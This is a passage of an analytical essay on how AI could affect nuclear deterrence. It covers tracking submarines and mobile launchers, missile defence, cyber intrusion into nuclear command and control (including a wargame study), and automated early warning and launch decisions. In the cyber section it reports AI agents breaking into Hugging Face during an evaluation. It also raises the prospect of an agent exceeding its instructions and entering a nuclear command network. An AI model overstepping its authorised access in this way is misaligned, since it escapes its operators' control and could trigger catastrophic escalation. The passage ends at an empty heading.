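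The US Navy set a precedent from about the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on this period. The navy never came close to being able to sink the whole submarine fleet at once, but the episode shows that a technologically advanced state can be slow to fix a weakness in its most important weapons.

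China's nuclear forces have been vulnerable for most of their history. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) models a Soviet strike on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and finds that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Results like these depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. In an earlier article, Wu criticised work on American nuclear superiority for assuming that the United States had perfect intelligence, but also thought that relying on uncertainty as a deterrent was too optimistic. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile tripled between 2020 and 2024, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), so a model of the 2010 force is weak evidence about today's.

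*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that because China has concentrated on silos, its nuclear forces remain much more vulnerable in the near term than their numbers suggest. It cites Israel's attack in June 2025, which greatly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's strike the same month on Russian strategic bombers at their bases. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, and hit more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

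These wars show that modern forces can find and hit mobile weapons in large numbers, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could disarm a nuclear power. A campaign against conventional missiles can succeed by destroying most of them over several days, while one against nuclear missiles would have to destroy nearly all of them in the first hours. China also has far more territory than Iran and is better able to keep drones and aircraft out of it.

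*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for concern. Pimpale argues that hidden weapons have been safe because finding them is too expensive, not because physics prevents it, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford a dense constellation of radar satellites to look for launchers on land and submarine wakes at sea. Other satellites would use lasers to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. A rival could build more launchers, but might have to spend more on each one than the leader spent on countering it.

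His own figures support a smaller saving. At two American launch companies, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI eliminated these expenses, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by at least two-thirds. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because research and testing account for much of the price of components. But AI that could replace so much engineering work in aerospace could probably do the same in most other industries, which would make it transformative. Intermediate AI is more likely to improve the analysis of data from sensors that states already have.

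Pimpale also suggests that very accurate, low-yield weapons could disarm an enemy while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to strike. This may be true of strikes on silos, but low-yield weapons work badly against moving targets because a smaller explosion has to land closer. If the lethal radius falls from 3 km to 1 km, destroying a launcher with a ten-minute head start on open ground takes 100 warheads instead of 11. A low-casualty strike on mobile forces would therefore need almost continuous tracking.

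### Why hiders may keep their advantage

The defending state can improve too, often cheaply. In 2007, China was worried about an American plan for radar satellites. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that China could not be sure its mobile missiles would survive a nuclear attack by an arsenal as large as America's, but doubted that the satellites could follow them continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. Lalwani describes some of these, including nets over roads and dummy vehicles that look and move like launchers. In a war, China could also shoot at the satellites, and none of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

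AI can also run the deception. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks introduced the idea of "fog of war machines", automated planners that decide what false evidence to show an enemy. RAND took up the idea in a January 2026 report by Zachary Burdette and six co-authors, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes software that would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and schedule real movements during gaps in satellite coverage. The software might also reveal some real forces to add to the confusion.

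Part of RAND's argument is mathematical. Combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of objects grows. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the three lists. Adding ten decoys raises this to about $6 \times 10^{36}$. But a computer does not have to check every combination, because speed and distance rule out most of them, and a good approximation may be enough for an attacker. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so it helps the hider only to the extent that decoys can create such cases. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's similar argument that some of these problems may be beyond any computer, but is not sure he would go that far himself.

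A sounder part of the argument is that no AI can analyse information it doesn't have. Fearon makes the related point that if a commander chooses between options by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will predict the choice. A launcher crew could pick its next hiding place the same way. An enemy couldn't predict the location but could still spot the launcher, so the method works best alongside cover from tunnels, nets and cloud.

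China already seems to be preparing to deceive enemy AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. They also practise feeding false data into an opponent's systems. How well this works against American sensors is unknown, probably to both sides.

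Submarines look even safer. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years, partly because underwater sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast. Advances that might help the United States hunt Chinese submarines would help China more in guarding the waters where they patrol. The US Navy also has fewer nuclear attack submarines to hunt with, down from 96 in its Atlantic and Pacific fleets in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and it would need them for many other tasks in a war.

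China is in a weaker position than Russia or the United States. *China's deep difficulty* (2025), published in an Australian policy institute's *The Strategist*, rejects the common claim that Chinese submarines are about to match American ones in quietness and reliability. If war came soon, China's retaliation would depend heavily on its launchers and on silo-based missiles that it could fire before an attack landed.

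### Missile defence as the other half of the strike

An attacker that can shoot down the surviving missiles does not have to find every launcher. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, each has one missile and a 3% chance of surviving. If a missile defence stops 80% of the missiles that reach it, each missile has a 0.6% chance of both surviving the strike and getting through, and the chance that none gets through rises from 5% to 55%. If the enemy fired all 100 missiles first, the same defence would let about 20 through. This difference between striking first and being struck first is why Kent and Thaler thought nationwide defences generally erode stability.

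Such a defence is extremely hard to build. It has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at twenty times the speed of sound, separate warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in less than half an hour. AI could improve the tracking and sorting, and might help design lighter interceptors. But the sorting software needs examples to learn from, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals have good reason to hide what their decoys look like or to fly misleading ones in tests. If better decoys cut the interception rate in the example to 40%, the chance that nothing gets through falls from 55% to 16%.

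Golden Dome, the current American programme, is meant to go further than earlier defences by placing interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks cheap manufacturing could make tens of thousands of them affordable. In his illustration, a missile costs \$1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs \$10 million, until AI lowers the interceptor's price to \$100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, whereas the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal, before the attacker adds any decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about \$3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

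Other states would also have years to find ways round it. Fearon lists manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, weapons placed briefly in orbit, underwater drones released near ports and small bombs smuggled in beforehand. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Fearon regards such adaptation as evidence that deterrence would survive. But it would also leave states with more weapons that are hard to count, and discovering an enemy bomb hidden in a city during a crisis would be very dangerous.

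### When belief is enough

Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can really do. This is compatible with Fearon's scepticism, because a leader planning a disarming strike has to be almost certain that it will work, while the other side will fear one if it seriously doubts that enough of its weapons would survive.

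That doubt already exists. Participants in a workshop at the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judged that Russia and China still seem to feel vulnerable to American nuclear pre-emption despite more than a decade of modernisation. American officials have given them some reason to. Stefanick quotes the American commander in the Pacific as saying in 2018 that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered", and cites a later report that the American navy was considering attacks on submarines in Russia's bastions.

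But even a state that feared exposure would have little reason to launch an all-out first strike on the United States, because it would still face American submarines it could not find. In the earlier threshold model, striking first would leave it about as badly off as being struck. The limited nuclear use that Acton considers more likely is still possible. The history fits this reasoning. The Soviet Union responded to American tracking by keeping its submarines closer to home, and China promised never to use nuclear weapons first even though its ability to retaliate was uncertain for decades.

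A change of posture is much more likely, and some changes are safer than others. Decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines make retaliation more certain without raising the risk of an accident or a hasty launch. Winter-Levy worries more about launchers that crash more often because they drive faster, and about crews that keep radio silence to avoid detection. Both practices, like launch on warning, can raise the risk of war even if the capability that prompted them never works.

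Improved tracking could also cause dangerous confusion in a conventional war. American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines would operate in the same waters as China's missile submarines. Beijing might be unable to tell whether a drone following one of its submarines was part of the naval battle or the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting such operations, even if that means giving up some of its conventional advantage.

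States would notice a breakthrough that relied on thousands of new satellites or interceptors, and they would have time to respond. But better software for analysing existing data might leave no trace, as Winter-Levy points out, so the exposed state would not know that it needed new countermeasures. A state whose rival had made no breakthrough could not be sure of that either, because the rival would look the same in both cases.

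This limits what a treaty could do. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite constellations, interceptors and the computing power used for military research, but doubts that a country in the lead would accept them. Such a country might have some reason to accept, since a rival that feels secure is less likely to launch in panic. Washington and Moscow did limit missile defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Under a new treaty, each side could count the other's interceptors and radar satellites, but not the improvements in the software that analyses the images.

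## Cyberattack on nuclear command

An attacker that cannot find all of an enemy's missiles and submarines might try to stop the order to fire them. That order passes through computers, and AI is getting good at breaking into computers. This raises the risk of war only if nuclear command systems have weak points an intruder can reach and leaders respond dangerously to the threat. A government that doubts its own command system might strike early or loosen its control over its weapons, while one with secret access to a rival's system might become overconfident and attack.

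### What a state could lose

Each part of a nuclear command system can stop working or give false information, and the consequences differ.

| Part | What it does | If it stops working | If it gives false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detect missile launches | Leaders cannot tell whether an attack is under way | Leaders see an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one |
| Communications | Carry warnings to leaders and let them consult | Leaders decide late, or without advice | Leaders act on an altered report |
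| Authentication | Proves that an order comes from someone entitled to give it | Crews reject a genuine order | Crews accept a forged one |
| Delivery of orders | Carries the order to submarines, bombers and launchers | Weapons that survive an attack stay unused | Crews act on a garbled or incomplete order |

False information is usually more dangerous than no information. Leaders who know a radar has failed can wait or check another source, but they have no reason to do either if they trust a false report. Losing information can still be dangerous in a crisis, because a blank screen looks the same whether a software fault or an attack caused it.

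How long a state can cope with an outage depends on its weapons. If it relies on launch on warning, its sensors and communications links have to work during the half-hour or less before enemy missiles land. If its missile submarines can stay hidden for weeks, it could spend days restoring contact with them and still retaliate.

### How much AI helps an intruder

AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real networks with little human help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR. But a nuclear command system is a far harder target than a commercial platform on the public internet. Lindsay (2019), a political scientist, thinks most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear command, but writes that the difficulty of gaining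 remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated".

Against a well-guarded target, stealth helps an intruder more than cheaper or faster attempts do. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of gaining access and a 5% chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the intruder out for good. An intruder who can make ten attempts succeeds about 8% of the time. One with unlimited attempts succeeds only 17% of the time, because the defender usually notices first. If AI also halved the chance of alerting the defender, the success rate would rise to 29%.

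To prevent retaliation, an intruder has to block every route a launch order might take. If the intruder has a 50% chance of blocking each of four independent routes, the chance of blocking all four is about 6%. If AI raises the chance for each route to 80%, the chance of blocking all four rises to 41%. Adding four more independent routes lowers the chance of blocking them all to 17%. Extra routes help much less if they all run the same software, because a single flaw could disable several at once.

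Isolation and old hardware also give some protection. Military networks with no internet connection are harder to reach, and analogue equipment has no software to subvert. But isolation is never complete, because people still have to maintain and update the network, and the old hardware is being replaced. In 2017 the United States began a programme costing more than \$77 billion to replace analogue equipment in its nuclear command system with digital technology, according to *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Concern about such technology goes back decades. President Reagan ordered a review of the command system's digital weaknesses after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager accidentally hacks into it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* favours fewer central hubs and more separate pathways, rather than a return to old hardware, so that no single failure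 can disable the whole system.

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws in their own systems. They can test their code openly and as often as they like, while an intruder risks discovery with every attempt. Their main disadvantage is that fixes take time. Engineers have to check any change to a nuclear command system very carefully, since a faulty update could do as much damage as an attack. If AI finds flaws faster than engineers can safely fix them, an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw before the defender can fix it.

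On 2 December 2026 three American agencies, including the codebreaking agency NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptography now used to keep messages secret and help prove who sent them. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Its guidance lists several encryption methods to remove, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA does not say anyone has broken them, and that the government does not approve any of them for national security systems.

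The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat, did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery, and declined to name the algorithms. Experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Because the algorithms are still secret, these announcements are not evidence that nuclear command has become less secure.

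### When a state doubts its own command

The traditional fear is that a government will use its nuclear weapons while it still can. In 1987 Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, warned that alarming analyses could make the superpowers so afraid for their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first. According to Schneider and colleagues, most writing since then on cyberattack and nuclear weapons has shared this fear.

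In the threshold model, the effect depends on when the government expects its command system to fail. With the earlier values of $a = 60$ for striking first and $b = 100$ for being struck first, the threshold is 60%. If the system works today but may fail tomorrow, waiting becomes more dangerous. If this raises $b$ to 120, for example, the threshold falls to 50%.

But an intruder may already be inside the system, and then the government cannot count on its own first strike either. Let $s$ be the chance that its orders get through, and assume that a botched strike leaves it as badly off as being struck first. Striking is then the cheaper choice only when

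$$p > \frac{sa + (1-s)b}{b}.$$

If $a$ is 60, $b$ is 100 and orders have a 50% chance of getting through, the threshold rises from 60% to 80%. Doubt about a command system can therefore make a government either more or less cautious.

A worried government can also loosen control by predelegating, which means letting field commanders fire without a further order, or by automating part of the decision. Either step makes retaliation harder to block, which should discourage an attack, but makes mistakes more likely. If 20 commanders have authority to fire, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake in a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

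### Why secret access cannot deter

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, think that people usually exaggerate the dangers of cyberwar, but they make an exception for a nuclear crisis in which one side can attack the other's nuclear command. In their view, cyber capabilities, unlike nuclear weapons, are better used than threatened, so they cannot deter in the same way. A missile still works after a state shows it to a rival, but a rival that learns of access to its network can repair or rearrange the system to block that access.

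Secrecy also makes bargaining harder. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100 and a war costing each side 20, two evenly matched states preferred any split between 30 and 70 to fighting. Suppose one of them secretly gains access to the other's nuclear command system, which raises its chance of winning to 95%. It will refuse anything below 75, but its rival still thinks the chances are even and will concede no more than 70. Revealing the access wouldn't help, because the rival would close it and the chances would return to even. But the advantage has to be very large to rule out a deal. If the access raised the chance of winning only to 70%, both sides would still prefer any split giving that state between 50 and 70 to fighting.

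The access may also disappear without warning, for example when the rival updates its software. Gartzke and Lindsay call the resulting pressure a cyber commitment problem. A state that wants to benefit from its access before losing it may have to back it up with visible military threats, such as putting forces on alert or moving them towards the crisis. Its rival would see these moves without knowing the reason for them.

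Fully testing an intrusion into an enemy's nuclear command could reveal it, so a leader may have to rely on an estimate of whether it will work. Suppose the harm to the leader's country is 0 if neither side attacks, 100 if the enemy strikes first, 20 if the leader strikes first and the intrusion disables the enemy's command, and 95 if the leader strikes first and it doesn't. A leader who thinks the intrusion has a 90% chance of working expects a first strike to bring harm of 27.5, and would strike if the chance of an enemy attack were above about 28%. If the true chance of the intrusion working is 50%, the expected harm is 57.5, and the leader should require about a 58% chance of attack, roughly twice the threshold set by the overconfident estimate.

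### What players did in a wargame

No cyberattack on nuclear command has happened in a nuclear crisis, so Schneider and colleagues tested these ideas in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Over about three hours, each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country facing a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first.

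The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an "exploit", meaning access that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour had the same kind of access to the team's system. The remaining teams had both or neither. The briefings described both in nearly identical words. In each case, an attack had a high chance of success, but nobody knew how long the effect would last.

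| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The share was almost 90% among teams with an exploit and lowest among teams with only a vulnerability.

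These results count against the traditional fear. Many players on teams that had only a vulnerability said it made them more restrained, often because they doubted their own weapons would work. That fits the version of the threshold model in which an intruder may already be inside the system. But some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating launch authority in advance or automating launch. One team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had only attacked the command system.

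Teams with an exploit were more aggressive. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks. Nineteen of these combined the exploit with other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, such as air strikes, and only four planned such attacks without it. Some players thought a cyberattack on nuclear command was less likely to cause escalation than other options because it was covert, but the neighbour might have disagreed once it found that it could no longer launch its weapons.

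The nuclear results are based on small numbers. If the teams were evenly spread and all played both scenarios, about nine of the 58 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and none of the 58 without one did. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. But the difference between 21% and 11% is about six teams against three, which could easily be chance. Some groups played only the first scenario, so the real numbers are somewhat smaller.

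Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggression to overconfidence. The high rate of use is weak evidence for that, because players knew from the briefing that the exploit would probably work. Better evidence is that a little over 30% of the teams without the exploit still included a cyberattack on nuclear command in their plans for the second scenario, with no information about whether they could carry one out.

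The game was also a deliberate worst case. Its designers think such a powerful exploit is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command system with few backups. The teams had no live opponent, so they never had to face the other side's response. Only about one player in six had nuclear expertise. The game did not involve AI, which would matter mainly by giving more states an exploit or the belief that they have one, and that belief could be nearly as dangerous as an actual exploit if real leaders are like the players.

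### Entanglement

A state might also attack a rival's nuclear command system without meaning to threaten its nuclear weapons. Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) describes this overlap as a form of "entanglement". In a conventional war each side has good military reasons to attack such systems, and the other side may see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. The result would be inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent.

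Acton gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attacks on the United States, but they also detect conventional missiles and so help defend bases in Europe. Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through. This would look to Washington like Russia preparing for nuclear war.

*Escalation through Entanglement* calls this kind of mistake "misinterpreted warning". It also describes the "damage-limitation window", a danger that does not require a mistake. A state that expects a war to turn nuclear may hope to save some of its cities by destroying enemy missiles on the ground or in flight. If it starts losing the satellites and radars it needs for this, it may decide to act while it still can. Even if the state understands that the enemy's aims are conventional, the attacks weaken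 its nuclear command, the risk that *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) examines.

The risk of inadvertent escalation predates AI. Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) among the most important works on the subject. Cyber operations increase the risk because a defender who finds an intruder can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. Lindsay notes that states have reason to penetrate a rival's nuclear command for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in wartime. With AI agents, it is also possible that nobody ordered the intrusion. An agent sent into a conventional air-defence network might exceed its instructions and enter a connected nuclear system.

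In June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian strategic bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is mildly reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear arsenal, so Russia had no reason to think that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. Russia would have more reason to expect a nuclear strike after a similar attack by the United States.

Separate satellites and networks for nuclear forces would reduce the danger of misreading, but they would be expensive and would show an enemy which systems to attack if it wanted to disarm its rival. Acton thinks the most fundamental step is for the United States to factor escalation into its decisions.

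### Red lines and a hotline

In September 2026 an American and a Chinese expert proposed limits on AI in this area. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had taken part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings published their proposals as *Advancing human control of military AI*, and Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe the main ones:

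- **Nuclear systems off limits.** Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, as well as against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons.
- **Human control over major cyberattacks.** Sisson argues that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.
- **An incident hotline.** Jiang proposes a dedicated military line for AI incidents. A government could use it to explain that its AI had acted by mistake or without permission, or that it was still finding out what had happened.

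Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

The red lines would help most against accidents, such as an agent that malfunctions or exceeds its instructions. They would do little about overconfident leaders, because they would still allow a human to order an attack on nuclear command. In the wargame, humans made every decision to use an exploit, and in the second scenario most teams that had one used it. A ban on all such attacks would address this, but neither side could check that the other was obeying it. Each side would also have to give up an advantage in a crisis, when it would want that advantage most.

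A hotline between Washington and Beijing may be too slow to contain automated cyber operations, which could escalate within minutes. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

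The two governments took a more modest step in the same direction when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The arrangements include no way to verify or enforce compliance, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees them as voluntary confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

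Even a call that someone answers at once may not settle whether an intrusion was deliberate. A government whose AI agent had strayed into a nuclear command system would call it an accident, but so would a government that had ordered the intrusion. Details of how the agent got in and what it did would make the claim easier to believe. But the other side could also use them to shut the agent out, so a government that wanted to keep its access would have a strong reason to withhold them.

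## Automation in nuclear warning and launch decisions

A nuclear command system can raise a false alarm even when nobody has broken into it. The danger depends on how much of the work people have left to machines, and the debate often conflates four arrangements. AI can search satellite and radar data for missile launches while an officer decides whether to believe the result. It can also advise commanders and leaders by summarising intelligence or suggesting responses. A leader can predelegate launch authority to commanders, which requires no AI. Finally, a machine can order a nuclear strike that no person has approved at the time.

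Launch on warning is a policy about when to launch. It can leave the decision entirely to a person, but that person would have only minutes to make it.

### Petrov and Perimeter

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch who had to judge the data Oko had sorted, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Oko used no machine learning, as Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), so the case is evidence about automated warning in general rather than AI in particular. If Petrov had passed on the alarm, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to fire, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But they would have had very little time to decide, and their own warning officer would have told them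 that missiles were on the way.

Perimeter was another Soviet system from the Cold War, but accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected signs of a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order to strike the United States. This design would combine delegated authority with launch by machine, because people would still fire the weapons but a machine would determine when they could. Perimeter did not use machine learning either. The American system for sending launch orders was less automated, because a person had to activate it before it delivered the order automatically.

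A system like Perimeter could make a leader more patient, because someone who is confident of retaliation even after the capital is destroyed has less reason to launch on warning. But the system could also launch by mistake if its sensors wrongly reported an attack while the General Staff was out of contact for some other reason. Suppose the daily chance of a false report is 1 in 10,000 and the daily chance of lost contact is 1 in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 27,000 years. But a heavy conventional bombardment could cause both on the same day, so requiring both conditions before launch would offer the least protection during a war.

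### Why most alarms are false

Like software that looks for missile launchers among lorries, a warning system searches for something so rare that most of its alarms are likely to be false. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is right is

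$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.0001 \times 0.99999} \approx 9\%.$$

If each period is one day, this system gives a false alarm about every 27 years and a real attack comes about every 270 years. Detecting every real attack would leave the chance that an alarm is right at 9%, because false alarms would still be about ten times as common as real attacks. For an alarm to be right 90% of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 900,000 per period.

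The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

An officer is therefore right to take the same alarm much more seriously in a crisis. But crises may produce more false alarms, because both sides move forces, hold exercises and test missiles. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, only half the alarms in the third row would be real. The officer could also be wrong about how likely an attack was before the alarm.

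A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a satellite and a radar each have the error rates above, and the prior chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. If their errors are independent, a warning from both is correct 99.9% of the time. If the radar also gives a false alarm in one in ten of the cases where the satellite does, the figure falls to about 50%. Running the same AI model on the data from both could create this kind of shared weakness.

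AI might reduce false alarms by recognising patterns that older software misses, but engineers have no recordings of nuclear attacks to train it on. Horowitz expects them to use simulated data, which makes hidden flaws more likely. They do have decades of data from days without an attack, as well as from missile tests and space launches, which should help a model learn to recognise launches and harmless events. These data would be much less help with a large attack during a war, when an enemy would be jamming sensors and using decoys.

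Testing is just as hard. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 900,000 days, engineers would have to run it on about 2.7 million days (more than 7,000 years) of data without a false alarm. Even then, the test would not cover deliberate deception. A nuclear rival would have more reason to hide a real attack than to fake one and suffer the retaliation, but a third party might want to fake one.

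### How sure a leader has to be

The earlier threshold model also works for launch on warning. If launching at a false alarm costs $m$, and waiting when the attack is real costs an extra $w$ in lost missiles, launching is the better choice only when the probability $p$ of a real attack satisfies

$$p > \frac{m}{m + w}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 95. A state with many submarines at sea loses little by waiting, so $w$ might be 5, and it should launch only if it is at least 95% sure. A state that keeps most of its weapons in silos might put $w$ at 60, which lowers the threshold to 61%. Neither state should launch on an alarm with a 9% chance of being right. An alarm with a 91% chance of being right would be enough only for the state with silos.

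The time available to decide also matters. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for checking a warning and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. It predicts that boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and so get closer before anyone detects them, will cut this to less than ten minutes. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast have long posed a similar problem, so the change is less drastic than these figures suggest, but more states are acquiring weapons that shorten warning time.

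AI could restore some of the lost time. Horowitz suggests that software that recognised a launch sooner would let leaders think more slowly and carefully. Three extra minutes would matter much more if leaders had eight minutes than if they had thirty. The extra time would help only if officials used it to check the alarm, and a leader who trusted the software completely might see no need to.

A government that fears losing its leadership or its army within hours in a conventional war may adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority to commanders. Horowitz thinks AI could strengthen that fear by making conventional war faster. But he also notes that states with nuclear weapons already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so faster warfare may not change their plans much.

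### Which states might automate dangerously

Horowitz's main argument is about how trust in a technology changes over time. People tend to expect more of a new technology than it can deliver, and if armed forces start using it at that stage, operators may stop looking for errors. Accidents and disappointments later reduce their trust while the technology keeps improving, until they trust it less than they should. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading ones that were already mature. In a warning centre, the equivalent mistake would be to ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. With enough experience, trust comes to match performance, and both kinds of mistake become rarer.

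Nuclear warning crews get very little experience of how often an AI model is wrong. Someone who uses translation software can find this out within days, but a warning crew may go years without a serious alarm and will probably never see a real attack. If engineers keep replacing the model with a better one, the crew may not have time to learn where each version fails. Horowitz accepts that a little too much distrust of the model could be useful here, as protection against accepting a false alarm.

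A state that is confident in its second-strike force has less reason to automate dangerously, because it gains little from systems that are faster but less reliable. Horowitz suggests this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. He thinks Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to take the risk.

Russia does not fit the argument very well. It has thousands of warheads and missile submarines at sea, so its ability to retaliate is not in much doubt. Horowitz includes it because Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's and may therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. According to SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, and the nuclear torpedo Poseidon will reportedly operate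 autonomously once deployed. A person may still order a Poseidon attack, but the torpedo has no crew to question a garbled order. The United States chose to put a crew on its new B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of US bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop".

North Korea and Pakistan are not great powers, but a nuclear launch by either could draw one in. The United States is committed to defending South Korea, and Pakistan's main rival is India. SIPRI points out that missiles travel between neighbours in less time, which increases the pressure to respond quickly.

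By the same logic, China should be somewhat tempted to automate too, because its submarines are noisy and many of its other missiles are in silos. The temptation would grow if AI made its mobile launchers easier to find. The Communist Party's insistence on central control is a reason not to automate, although Horowitz thinks autocratic rule could also encourage automation. A ruler who distrusts the army may want fewer people between himself and the weapons, and could automate the steps that carry out an order while still making the decision himself. That would remove soldiers who might disobey, but it could also remove someone who might recognize a false alarm, as Petrov did.

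### Whether a leader would hand over the decision

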